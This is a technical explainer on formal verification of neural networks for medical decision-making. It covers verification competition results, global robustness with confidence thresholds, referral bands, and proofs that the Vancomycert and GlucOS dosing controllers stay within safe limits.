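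Listing every combination quickly becomes impractical, so Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex to avoid most of them. It represents each ReLU with two variables, one for the unit's input and one for its output. The solver starts with values that may violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time, using an extension of the simplex method for linear programs. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when necessary, and in their experiments it could ignore many units. The same group later built Marabou, a more general successor. Marabou was not among the tools in the 2026 competition, where the best performers combined bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

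### The worst case

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Wurm's result is the counterpart for proving a bound, and both problems have the same exponential worst case.

Verification is difficult because a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built this way from formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables. Each variable became an input between 0 and 1, and the network had a violating input only if some assignment of true and false satisfied the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. Even so, Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 queries correctly.

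The time a query takes depends on how many units are unstable within its input set, which may be far fewer than the total. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) uses this to verify many inputs together. Its tool, BaVerLy, groups inputs that switch on nearly the same units, bounds each one separately through the early layers, and then analyses the group jointly. If the joint proof fails, the tool identifies one suspect input, checks it separately and continues with the others.

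In tests on image classifiers, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as checking the inputs one by one, and in the best case it cut the total time from 24 hours to 6. A hospital that wanted a separate proof for each of several thousand patients would have a similar task, but the time saved would depend on how similarly the network processed the patients' data.

### Finding the inputs beyond a threshold

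When a yes-or-no query finds that the property is false, a single counterexample shows that some possible reading changes the decision, but not whether such readings make up 2% or 60% of the input set. The inverse problem is to find the preimage, which is the set of inputs that produce a score on a given side of the threshold.

Suppose the alarm threshold in the example is 0.5. The alarm sounds when x is at most 0.3, which covers 65% of the range from −1 to 1. A verifier doesn't know this in advance, but it can derive two linear bounds from the triangles:

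0.3 − 0.5x ≤ y ≤ 1.05 − 0.75x.

The lower bound is at least 0.5 when x is at most −0.4, so the alarm certainly sounds there. This region is an under-approximation of the preimage and covers 30% of the range. The upper bound is below 0.5 when x is above about 0.73, so the alarm certainly stays silent there. The region up to about 0.73 is an over-approximation of the preimage and covers 87% of the range. Between −0.4 and about 0.73, the bounds don't determine whether the alarm sounds.

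Splitting at x = 0 improves both results. The alarm sounds for the whole left half. In the right half, the new bounds are 0.8 − x ≤ y ≤ 0.8 − 0.5x, so the alarm certainly sounds up to x = 0.3 and is certainly silent above x = 0.6. The under-approximation now matches the true preimage, and a second split at x = 0.5 makes the over-approximation exact too.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a tool that automates this process. Computing an exact preimage is intractable for networks with many inputs, so the tool approximates it, repeatedly splitting the subproblem with the largest gap between the preimage and its approximation. It adjusts the slopes to make the proved region as large as possible, and these slopes can differ from the ones that give the best worst-case bound. In the example, a slope of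 0 gives the largest proved region, whereas 0.5 gave the best worst-case bound.

Every input in the under-approximation provably has the required output, so the user can stop the tool at any time and still have a valid result. The tool estimates the size of each region from random samples and can add confidence intervals. On control tasks it ran at least ten times as fast as its predecessor. For image classifiers, it also completed three times as many of the harder queries in which an attacker can change a patch of the picture.

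For a patient near a threshold, the preimage could show what share of the measurement error range would set off the alarm. That share is a probability only if every value in the range is equally likely, and true values are usually more likely to lie near the reading than at the edge of the instrument's tolerance. PREMAP2 also accepts unequal weights, so a developer could use the instrument's actual error distribution.

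### What verifiers could do in 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition contained 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The tools ran on rented cloud machines, and the winner used one graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Its results varied widely between the sets of queries, as these figures from Ladner and colleagues show:

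| Task | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit per query | Answered by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sentences sent to chatbots | 30 | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | About 6 minutes on average | 100% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% |
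| Larger photographs, 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| Full-size photographs (VGGNet-16) | 150,528 | 138 million | About 20 minutes on average | 100% |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |

The sentence filters are the closest in size to a clinical risk model that uses a few dozen measurements. One of the two networks screens medical questions. For each of 1,080 sets of reworded sentences, the verifier had to determine whether the network gave the whole set the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 sets and disproved it for the other 662. Verifiers can settle queries about networks of this size in seconds, but a network trained to resist rewording may still fail most of them.

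As in glucose prediction, the network in the aircraft parts task reads a series of sensor values over time. The properties to verify include monotonicity and tolerance of errors of 5% to 40% in up to 16 of the values. Seven tools answered all 62 queries.

A network's parameter count doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the network with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but their attention layers multiply values together, and multiplication is harder to relax than a ReLU. In another set, the network that controls a small simulated drone has just 275 parameters, yet only two tools solved all 80 queries about it, and no other tool solved more than nine.

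A competing tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. The set's creators had removed any query for which they could find a counterexample, so an incorrect proof claim could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, so its reported proofs are weak evidence that the properties are true.

Counterexamples can also be hard to find. The creators of one set planted counterexamples where standard search methods tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found 7.

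The competition also shows how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It proved 544 properties, about a quarter as many as the winner. This comparison somewhat understates what simple methods can do, because the creators of several sets had removed the queries that basic bound propagation could prove.

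A larger experiment in the same report gives a better idea of how often a strong verifier fails on unselected inputs. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5%. The share ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across the six networks, even though Kaulen had trained them all to be easier to verify.

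Training a network to tolerate changes to its input can reduce its accuracy. One network, trained to tolerate small changes to each pixel, classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the queries about it. A network of the same design, trained to tolerate changes four times as large, classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly, though the verifier timed out on only 1.3% of queries.

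Building a competitive verifier has become much quicker. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to create Vibecheck in two months. Vibecheck came second in the competition, answering 3,108 queries with no recorded errors. The competition also adopted a new file format that can describe several copies of a network in one query. Developers can use it to state properties that compare two patients, such as monotonicity, in a form that different verifiers can read.

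## Why decisions at the threshold cannot be stable, and what is proved instead

A proof of local robustness covers one patient's readings and the values close to them. A hospital will also see patients unlike any in the developers' data, so a proof of global robustness would be more useful. In its simplest form, global robustness requires that no two inputs within measurement error of each other lead to different decisions, and no useful model meets this requirement.

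### Why some nearby inputs get different decisions

Suppose a model clears patient a, whose score is below t, and sounds the alarm for patient b, whose score is at or above t. Suppose also that the inputs can take every value between those of the two patients. A simple procedure then finds two inputs, as close together as anyone likes, that get different decisions:

1. Take the input halfway between a and b and compute its score.
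2. If the score is below t, let this input replace a. Otherwise, let it replace b.
3. Repeat with the new pair.

The two inputs always get different decisions, and each round halves the distance between them. If a and b differ only in potassium, with values of 4 and 6 mmol/L, ten rounds leave a gap of about 0.002 mmol/L. The procedure also works on any connected set of inputs if it follows a path inside the set instead of a straight line.

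The halving argument applies to any score, but it is more informative when the score is continuous, as it is for a ReLU network with or without a final sigmoid. The two inputs then converge to a point where the score is exactly t, so their scores also approach t. If the score can jump, as in a decision tree, it could go from 0.2 to 0.8 between two almost identical inputs, and neither score would look borderline.

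The argument applies to every model except those that give everyone the same decision or decide only on categories, such as sex, that have no intermediate values. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) likewise state in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that "no useful classifier can be robust everywhere."

### Requiring stability only above a level

Researchers therefore require stability only for inputs far enough from the threshold. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, measure this by the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it assigns to any class. For a model that predicts a disease with probability p and changes its decision at 0.5, the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Their property has two parameters, an input error ε and a confidence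 level κ:

If x and x′ differ by at most ε and conf(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x′).

This version is asymmetric because only x has to be confident. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) introduces a symmetric version that requires the same class only when confidence exceeds κ at both inputs.

They compare the asymmetric and symmetric properties on a model with a single input x and probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so the decision changes at x = 0. The confidence is above 0.75 when x is more than about 1.1 from zero. An input error of up to 1.5 can turn a confident input of 1.1 into −0.4, which changes the decision and breaks the asymmetric property. The symmetric property still holds, because confident inputs on opposite sides of zero are at least 2.2 apart. With this error, the asymmetric property needs a minimum confidence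 of about 0.82, and the symmetric property needs about 0.68.

The symmetric version suits a clinic that passes every low-confidence case to a person. It guarantees that two readings within measurement error of each other never lead to opposite confident decisions. However, the model may confidently clear a patient whose true values lie on the alarm side of the threshold, where its confidence is low. The asymmetric version rules this out, so it gives better protection when a missed case is worse than a false alarm.

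Developers have to adapt confidence when t is not 0.5. With t = 0.1, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.11 is barely over the threshold, yet the network's confidence that the patient is healthy is 0.89. Developers can correct for this by adding 2.20 to z, the value that enters the sigmoid, which moves the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 without changing any decision.

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) define a network's confidence in a class using raw outputs instead of probabilities, as the output for that class minus the highest output for any other class. A network is δ-globally robust for a class if no permitted error changes the decision for any input whose confidence in that class is at least δ. They compute the smallest δ for which this is true.

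Each class has its own smallest δ, so a developer can find one value for "no alarm" and another for "alarm". The property also has a targeted form, which forbids only switches to a named class.

### Comparing two copies of the network

Verifiers check global robustness on two copies of the network, as Kushner and colleagues did for monotonicity, and constrain the two inputs to be within ε of each other. The verifier searches for a pair of inputs for which the first copy's confidence is above κ and the second copy gives a different class. If no such pair exists, the network has the asymmetric property at level κ.

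A proof at one level also holds at every higher level, because fewer inputs qualify. Binary search can therefore find the smallest level at which the proof succeeds. Athavale and colleagues (2024) try 0.5, then 0.75 if that fails, and keep halving the remaining interval until they know the level to the nearest 0.05. For a network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks, the search took 45 seconds and gave a level of 0.75.

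The verifier, Marabou, cannot handle the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, so the method approximates that function with straight segments. With three classes, the approximation can understate the confidence by up to 0.17. Certifying a level of 0.90 therefore requires running the check at 0.73, and some of the counterexamples it finds may not be real.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen search for the most confident input whose decision a permitted error can change. The smallest safe δ lies just above that input's confidence. Their tool, VHAGaR, uses the mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues for both copies of the network. Encoding two copies instead of one doubles the number of 0–1 variables and squares the number of on-and-off combinations in the worst case.

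VHAGaR reduces the work by using what the two copies have in common. If the permitted error blackens one pixel of an image, every first-layer unit that does not take that pixel as input has the same value in both copies, so one variable can represent both. As the solver runs, it narrows the range for the safe δ. Each input whose decision it changes gives a lower bound, and its proofs give an upper bound. A user who stops the solver early should use the upper bound.

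On small image classifiers with a three-hour limit, the gap between the two bounds averaged 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also estimated δ by testing dataset images. VHAGaR's lower bound was on average 9.2 times as high as the one from testing, so a developer who relied on test cases could set the level much too low. Part of the difference may arise because VHAGaR also covers images of meaningless noise, which never occur in practice.

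### What verifiers have proved so far

The networks in the 2024 confidence paper had at most 50 neurons. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, tried to make verification easier by replacing weighted sums with logic gates and dividing each numerical input into at most 20 steps, so that a solver for true-or-false formulas could check the result.

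Their networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates and were mostly as accurate as the earlier ones. Queries took longer near the smallest safe level, and larger networks for the credit data often exceeded the eight-hour limit. Kresse and colleagues could not reproduce the 2024 paper's run times. Some queries took minutes, while the paper reported less than 60 seconds for most.

TwoSafe, the tool from the 2026 paper, works on ordinary ReLU networks. It bounds the difference between the two copies directly, because bounding each copy separately and then subtracting loses too much information. In a small example from the paper, both copies receive the same input, so their outputs are identical, but separate bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 1. TwoSafe also splits the input set into overlapping pieces, because without the overlap it could miss a pair of inputs on opposite sides of a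 cut.

Athavale and colleagues report these results for TwoSafe, with a limit of two hours per query:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Error ε | Level κ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.5 s | Proved, 2 s |
| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timed out | Proved, 58 s |
| Particle detection | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved, 0.7 s | Proved, 38 s |
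| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timed out | Proved, 6,914 s |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved, 182 s | Proved, 146 s |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved, 1.4 s | Proved, 11 s |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Refuted, 11 s |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timed out | Proved, 11 s |

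The counterexample in the seventh row settles the asymmetric case too, because two confident inputs with different classes violate both versions.

Clinical measurement errors are often much larger than those in the table. The wearable-sensor inputs run from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.01 is 0.5% of the range. When a home glucose meter reads 180 mg/dL, the true value may be 32 mg/dL higher, which is about 9% of a range from 40 to 400. However, the wearable-sensor proofs allow all 561 inputs to be wrong at once, and a risk model has far fewer inputs.

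A proof of this kind is also empty if no input reaches the level κ, because the property then holds without protecting anyone. Kresse and colleagues found that on an income dataset, with errors of four or five steps, no input reached the level their search returned. Athavale and colleagues found inputs above the level for every network in the table except ACAS Xu.

The 2024 paper did not include such a check, and some of its results need one. The credit network kept its level of 0.75 even for the largest input errors. If an error is large enough to turn any applicant's data into any other's, a network that makes both decisions can pass only if no applicant reaches that level.

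The paper also reports that two other two-class networks are robust at levels above 0.5. A two-class network's confidence is exactly 0.5 only when the classes tie. By the halving argument, these networks can be robust at every level above 0.5 only if numerical inputs never change their decisions.

### From a proved limit to a referral band

A hospital can use such a guarantee to set a referral band, a range of scores around the threshold in which the model makes no decision and passes the case to a person. Developers can calculate the band's width from a proved limit on how fast the score changes with the input.

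Suppose a verifier has proved that the score changes by at most 0.02 for each 1 mg/dL change in glucose, and that a reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL. The error can shift the score by at most 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. With a threshold of t = 0.5, only scores between 0.3 and 0.7 can cross it, so the model refers those patients and classifies the rest.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that checks a proposed limit on this shift. For each unit, SABRE tracks the difference between the unit's values in the two copies. When a bound is too loose, it splits the problem into cases according to which copy has the larger value. In the paper's small example, splitting on a single unit's own value leaves the bounds on the output difference at −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference between the copies tightens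 them to −0.067 and 0.15.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, and it solved more than the existing methods they compared it with. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because knowing which copy has the larger value does not determine whether the unit is on or off in either copy.

Tobler and colleagues calculate a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input, and reuse that limit for every patient. For each layer, they bound the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the product of these factors bounds how much the whole network can stretch one. Their program then compares the margin between the outputs with the limit multiplied by the input error. This takes about 8 milliseconds per case.

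Tobler and colleagues also proved that the program itself is correct, after finding serious faults in an earlier one by Leino and colleagues. The earlier program certified any input whose outputs were all equal, however large the error, even though no decision can be stable at a tie. Another fault let Tobler and colleagues build a misleading network for handwritten digits. The earlier program certified 98% of 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust, but they changed the network's decision for 8,682 of the certified images.

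Leino and colleagues' training method builds the referral band into the network by adding an output that means "no decision", which the network returns when the margin is too small.

The halving argument also applies at the edges of the band. With a band from 0.3 to 0.7, the model clears a patient who scores 0.299 and refers one who scores 0.301. The band cannot remove every abrupt change, but it prevents an error from turning a clearance directly into an alarm. A band from 0.4 to 0.6, as in the symmetric property, would be enough to prevent that. The wider band also ensures that whenever the model issues a clearance or an alarm, the patient's true score is on the same side of t as the recorded one.

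### How many patients the band refers

A fixed shift in probability works badly with a low threshold. If t = 0.1 and the score can shift by 0.2, the band covers every score from 0 to 0.3, so the model can never classify anyone as low-risk.

Bounding the shift in z gives a better result, because the sigmoid compresses changes near 0 and 1. Suppose an error can move z by at most 0.8. With t = 0.5, the band runs from 0.31 to 0.69, almost the same as before. With t = 0.1, it runs from 0.05 to 0.20, so the model can clear patients whose predicted risk is below 5%.

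The number of referrals depends on how many patients have scores in the band. Results from image classifiers give a rough idea of the range. Tobler and colleagues certified 96% of test images of handwritten digits and 84% of images of clothing, so a system that referred every uncertified case would refer 4% of the digits and 16% of the clothing. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, their network classified 58% of images correctly, and 36% were both correct and certified.

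The level κ does not measure the share of patients in the band, where an error can change the decision. Multiplying z by ten changes neither the decisions nor which patients are in the band, but in the one-input example it raises the required level from 0.82 to more than 0.999999. Developers should therefore report this share along with the level.

A more accurate instrument narrows the band. If the glucose reading could be wrong by only 5 mg/dL, the band would shrink from 0.3–0.7 to 0.4–0.6. The hospital can also check local robustness for each patient in the band, since many may have stable decisions that the overall limit is too crude to show.

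Training the network to respond less steeply also narrows the band, but it can make the model less accurate. If the true risk rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over 10 mg/dL, a model whose prediction can change by at most 0.02 per mg/dL can rise by only 0.2, so its prediction must be wrong by at least 0.15 at one end of that interval.

### Stable decisions that are wrong

All of these properties compare the network's outputs with each other, not with the patient's actual condition, so a stable decision can still be wrong.

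*Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem by drawing the true boundary between two classes alongside the network's. The network may misclassify a small island inside the correct region, or a bulge where its boundary departs from the true one. An input well inside either area can have a large margin and a stable decision that is wrong.

Sun and colleagues look for these regions by size and shape, and treat small isolated ones as suspect. That would be risky in medicine, where a small isolated region may represent a rare disease that the network has learned correctly.

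A decision can be certified as stable and still be wrong. For the images of clothing, Tobler and colleagues certified 83.65% of the test set, but only 79.54% was both certified and correctly classified, so about one certified decision in twenty was wrong. In a hospital, patients with wrong but certified decisions would be outside the referral band, and nobody would review their cases. These proofs do not address calibration, which concerns whether high confidence usually goes with being right.

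### When the decision ought to change

Some small differences near a threshold are real. If a patient's glucose falls from 71 to 69 mg/dL, an alarm set at 70 should sound. A robustness property treats values within ε of each other as possible readings of the same glucose level, so ε should be no larger than the measurement error. If a developer doubles ε to be safe, the property requires the network to disregard real deterioration.

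A referral band can also delay an alarm. As a patient with sepsis gets worse, the score may rise from 0.25 to 0.75 over several hours. With a band from 0.3 to 0.7, staff receive a referral at 0.3, but the automatic alarm sounds at 0.7 instead of 0.5. If nobody reviews the referral promptly, the patient is worse off than without the band.

When missed cases do more harm than false alarms, a one-sided band avoids this delay. The model sounds the alarm at 0.5 as before and refers only patients who score between 0.3 and 0.5. A patient whose true score is at least 0.5 cannot have a recorded score below 0.3, so every such patient gets either an alarm or a referral. The hospital accepts some false alarms but has fewer cases to review.

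Categorical inputs need separate treatment, because changing one entry, such as a drug allergy, may rightly reverse a recommendation. The robustness checks usually hold these inputs fixed, so they do not cover a wrong entry in the record. Such an error can change the output even when the network's confidence is high. Athavale and colleagues (2024) checked a network that predicts reoffending and found a case in which changing the recorded ethnicity changed the predicted class, although the network's confidence was 0.969. Developers who want a proof to cover a wrong entry have to include the alternative value in the input set.

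## Proving that a dosing network never exceeds a safe limit

The properties so far concern a network's output at a single moment. When a network sets repeated doses, each dose changes the measurements behind the next one, and individually reasonable doses can add up to an overdose. *Vancomycert* gives a proof that covers any number of doses. Its network sets the dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours from five inputs: the drug's concentration in the blood, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, so the researchers set out to prove that, in their model of the body, the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

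### How the concentration rises and falls

The one-compartment model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, V. A swallowed dose, D, enters the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant, kₐ, and leaves it at a rate set by an elimination constant, kₑ. The concentration t hours after the dose is

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

It rises while absorption outpaces elimination, and then falls. The peak comes at

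t_peak = ln(kₐ / kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

Suppose kₐ is 0.2 per hour, kₑ is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres. The concentration from each dose then peaks at D / (2V) after about 6.9 hours, so a 1,000 mg dose adds at most 10 mg/L.

After several doses, the total concentration is the sum of each dose's contribution. The researchers call this sum an overestimate, reasoning that the body removes the drug faster at higher concentrations. In this model, however, the rate of removal is proportional to the concentration, so the sum is exact.

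### A condition on a single dose

Suppose the concentration is c when the next dose is due, and the network chooses the dose f(c). The researchers require that, for every c from 0 to C_safe,

c + C(f(c), t_peak) ≤ C_safe.

The current concentration plus the new dose's peak must stay within the limit. With a limit of 20 mg/L, the example network may give at most 100 × (20 − c) mg, where c is the current concentration in mg/L. This is 500 mg when c is 15. The condition overestimates the combined peak because the older drug declines while the body absorbs the new dose. If all the older drug is already in the blood, a 500 mg dose given at 15 mg/L raises the total to only about 15.3 mg/L.

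With kₐ, kₑ and V fixed, the condition is linear in the concentration and the dose, as Marabou requires. The researchers write it in Vehicle, a language for stating properties of networks. Vehicle produces the queries for Marabou and matching definitions for Rocq, a proof assistant that checks mathematical proofs. Marabou searches for an input that leads to too large a dose, covering every combination of a concentration up to C_safe, a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C, a white cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, an age of 18 to 89 and a weight of 50 to 100 kg.

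Vehicle cannot express the exponential terms exactly, so the user supplies upper and lower bounds for them. The property combines these bounds so that any error overestimates the peak. The paper's text reverses the two cases that determine which bound to use, but its code has them right.

### The last 1% below the limit

To prove that the total is at most C_safe, a verifier searches for a total greater than C_safe. Marabou cannot handle this strict inequality, so the tools replace "greater than" with "at least". The researchers call the replacement unsound, although here it would only make Marabou reject a network whose highest total is exactly C_safe. They instead required the total to be strictly below C_safe, so that a counterexample is a total of at least C_safe.

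No network can meet the strict version when c equals C_safe, because even a zero dose leaves the total at the limit rather than below it. The researchers therefore split the property in two. For concentrations up to 99% of the limit, the current concentration plus the new peak must be below C_safe. Between 99% and 100%, the dose must be below a tiny amount, ε, and any dose below ε counts as zero.

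The requirement that doses not be negative has the same problem. It becomes a requirement that they be greater than zero, but a ReLU often outputs zero, so the researchers add a small positive offset to the output. The network therefore always recommends a tiny dose near the limit, and the guarantee depends on the delivery system ignoring that dose.

### From one dose to any number

The researchers use Rocq to show that the one-dose condition is enough for a whole course of treatment. The proof is by induction:

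1. The condition keeps the total within the limit after the first dose.
2. Suppose the total has stayed within the limit up to the time of a later dose. Call the concentration at that moment c′.
3. Every earlier dose has already peaked, so together they can only fall from c′.
4. The new dose adds at most its peak, and the condition keeps c′ plus that peak within C_safe. The total therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, and steps 2 to 4 apply again.

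Step 3 requires the interval between doses to be at least t_peak. In the example, 12 hours is comfortably longer than 6.9.

The usual alternative is closed-loop reachability, in which a tool computes all the states the patient could be in after one dose, then repeats the calculation from those states for each later dose. Each step adds approximation error. Suppose 80% of a drug concentration c remains after 12 hours and the controller then adds 10 − 0.5c mg/L. The next concentration is 10 + 0.3c, so any uncertainty about c shrinks to 30% with each dose. A crude method that bounds the remaining drug and the new dose separately adds their uncertainties, which are 80% and 50% of the uncertainty about c, so its interval grows by 30% with each dose. After ten doses, a starting range of 9 to 11 mg/L becomes an interval about 28 mg/L wide, although the true range has shrunk almost to zero.

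Tools such as NNV track the states more tightly than the induction does, but *Vancomycert* notes that their errors still compound, so the tools can only cover a finite number of steps. The induction avoids this because each step starts again from the whole range between 0 and C_safe. VerSAILLE, an earlier method for aircraft collision avoidance, also combines a property of the network with a separate proof about the system over unlimited time.

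### Drug already in the blood at the start

The theorem allows a patient to start treatment with vancomycin already in the blood, at any concentration c up to C_safe. Read literally, the paper's definitions use c to choose the first dose, f(c), but leave c out of the total concentration, which adds up only the doses from f(c) onward. The Rocq definitions printed in the paper have the same form.

This omission can cause the condition to permit an unsafe dose. In the example, suppose a patient starts at 15 mg/L and receives the largest permitted first dose, 500 mg. Twelve hours later, that dose contributes 4.2 mg/L and the starting drug another 4.5 mg/L, but the model's total includes only the 4.2 mg/L from the dose. The condition then permits a second dose of 1,579 mg, and the true concentration peaks at about 20.9 mg/L, above the limit of 20 mg/L.

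The theorem has no such gap for a patient who starts with no vancomycin. Measuring the concentration before each dose would give the network the correct figure, 8.7 mg/L, which limits the second dose to 1,127 mg. Adding c × e^(−kₑt) to the total would repair the theorem. This term only decreases over time, so the same induction still works if the body has fully absorbed the starting drug.

### What the guarantee depends on

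Rocq checks the induction but not Marabou's result. Vehicle passes that result to Rocq as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the theorem. Such bugs are a practical concern, since verifiers gave wrong answers in the 2026 competition. The researchers hope to have Vehicle produce certificates that a proof assistant can check.

The proof also assumes that the patient's kₐ, kₑ and V, which the user enters before verification, are correct and stay constant. Vancomycin leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, which it can damage, so kₑ may fall during treatment. *Vancomycert* cites a study in which 31.7% of patients developed kidney damage from the drug. If kₑ halves in the example, a 2,000 mg dose that should peak at 20 mg/L reaches about 25 mg/L.

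The simulated patients used for training had volumes that depended on age and weight. Including this dependence would have made the verified condition nonlinear, so a proof uses a single volume V for all weights from 50 to 100 kg. The proof is valid only for patients whose volume is at least V.

A patient can also leave the verified range by getting better. A white cell count below 7,500 is normal in a healthy adult, but the input set excludes it. The proof does not cover the doses the network recommends from then on.

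The researchers trained the network on synthetic data from 50 simulated patients, whose doses came from a fixed rule, to show that a trained network could meet the condition. They did not evaluate the network's clinical performance. A network that always recommended doses near zero would also meet the condition, but it would leave the infection untreated.

### Swallowed doses and infusions

The concentration formula is for a drug taken by mouth, but doctors treat serious infections outside the intestines with intravenous vancomycin. The body absorbs vancomycin poorly by mouth, according to Pfizer's *Prescribing Information*. The FDA label for a vancomycin injection lists septicemia, endocarditis and bone infections among the conditions for which oral use is not approved, because it is ineffective.

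Oral vancomycin is the standard treatment for *Clostridioides difficile* colitis, a bowel infection, but some of the drug can reach the blood. *An Unusual Case of Ototoxicity with Use of Oral Vancomycin* cites a series of ten patients, four of whom had blood levels of 1.0 to 3.1 mg/L. Rakočević and Guevarra (2024), in *Systemic Absorption of Oral and Rectal Vancomycin in a Critically Ill Patient*, warn that absorption is unpredictable in critically ill patients. The absorption constant is therefore hard to know in the patients most likely to be overdosed by this route.

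The one-compartment model fits poorly after an infusion. Pfizer gives average concentrations for people with normal kidneys who receive repeated one-hour infusions of 1 g: about 63 mg/L at the end of an infusion, 23 mg/L two hours after it ends and 8 mg/L eleven hours after it ends. The concentration falls by about 40% an hour over the first two hours and by about 11% an hour over the next nine, so no single kₑ fits both periods. Extending the slower decline back to the end of the infusion gives 29 mg/L, less than half the reported 63 mg/L.

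The induction would still work with a better formula, because in the standard multi-compartment models each infusion's contribution to the blood concentration also falls once the infusion ends. The researchers would need to replace the peak in the one-dose condition with the peak from the new formula and verify the network again.

For serious infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, doctors also target total exposure over a day rather than the peak. Guideline Central's *Therapeutic Monitoring Of Vancomycin For Serious Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus Aureus Infections* (2020) recommends a ratio of 400 to 600 between that exposure and the lowest concentration that stops the bacteria growing. If that concentration is 1 mg/L, the target corresponds to an average of 17 to 25 mg/L. Setting C_safe at 25 mg/L would keep the average from going too high, but it would rule out the standard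 infusions that reach 63 mg/L. Setting it above 63 mg/L would allow those infusions, but also an average far beyond the target.

### A verified limit around any controller

In *GlucOS*, an automated insulin delivery system, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) put verified code between the learned controller and the pump, so they did not have to prove anything about the network. The verification still holds if the user replaces the network.

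Every five minutes, two controllers calculate how much insulin to deliver. One is a neural network that anticipates meals, and the other is a simple controller that reacts only to measured glucose and recent insulin. Over a long enough period, any two correct controllers should deliver about the same total, so the network should differ mainly in timing. The code lets the network's total exceed the simple controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs without eating.

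If the background rate is 1 unit an hour, for example, the network can be at most 3 units ahead of the simple controller. Suppose it has delivered 2.5 units more than the simple controller would have over the past three hours. It now requests 1.4 units, and the simple controller requests 0.4. Only 0.5 units of the allowance remain, so the pump delivers 0.9. If the expected meal never comes, the glucose that the body normally produces should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours.

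The researchers tested the limit on 21 virtual patients, including a test in which the network deliberately requested ten times its usual dose:

| Controller | Average time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% |
| Network alone | 88.4% |
| Network with the limit | 86.8% |
| Tenfold doses, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold doses with the limit | 78.2% |

The limit worsens the working network's result by 1.6 percentage points and prevents most of the harm from the faulty network. The paper does not report how much of the remaining 21.8% in the last test was hypoglycemia, which is the greater danger. That share cannot be determined from the proof, which covers the code that limits the insulin and not the patient's glucose.

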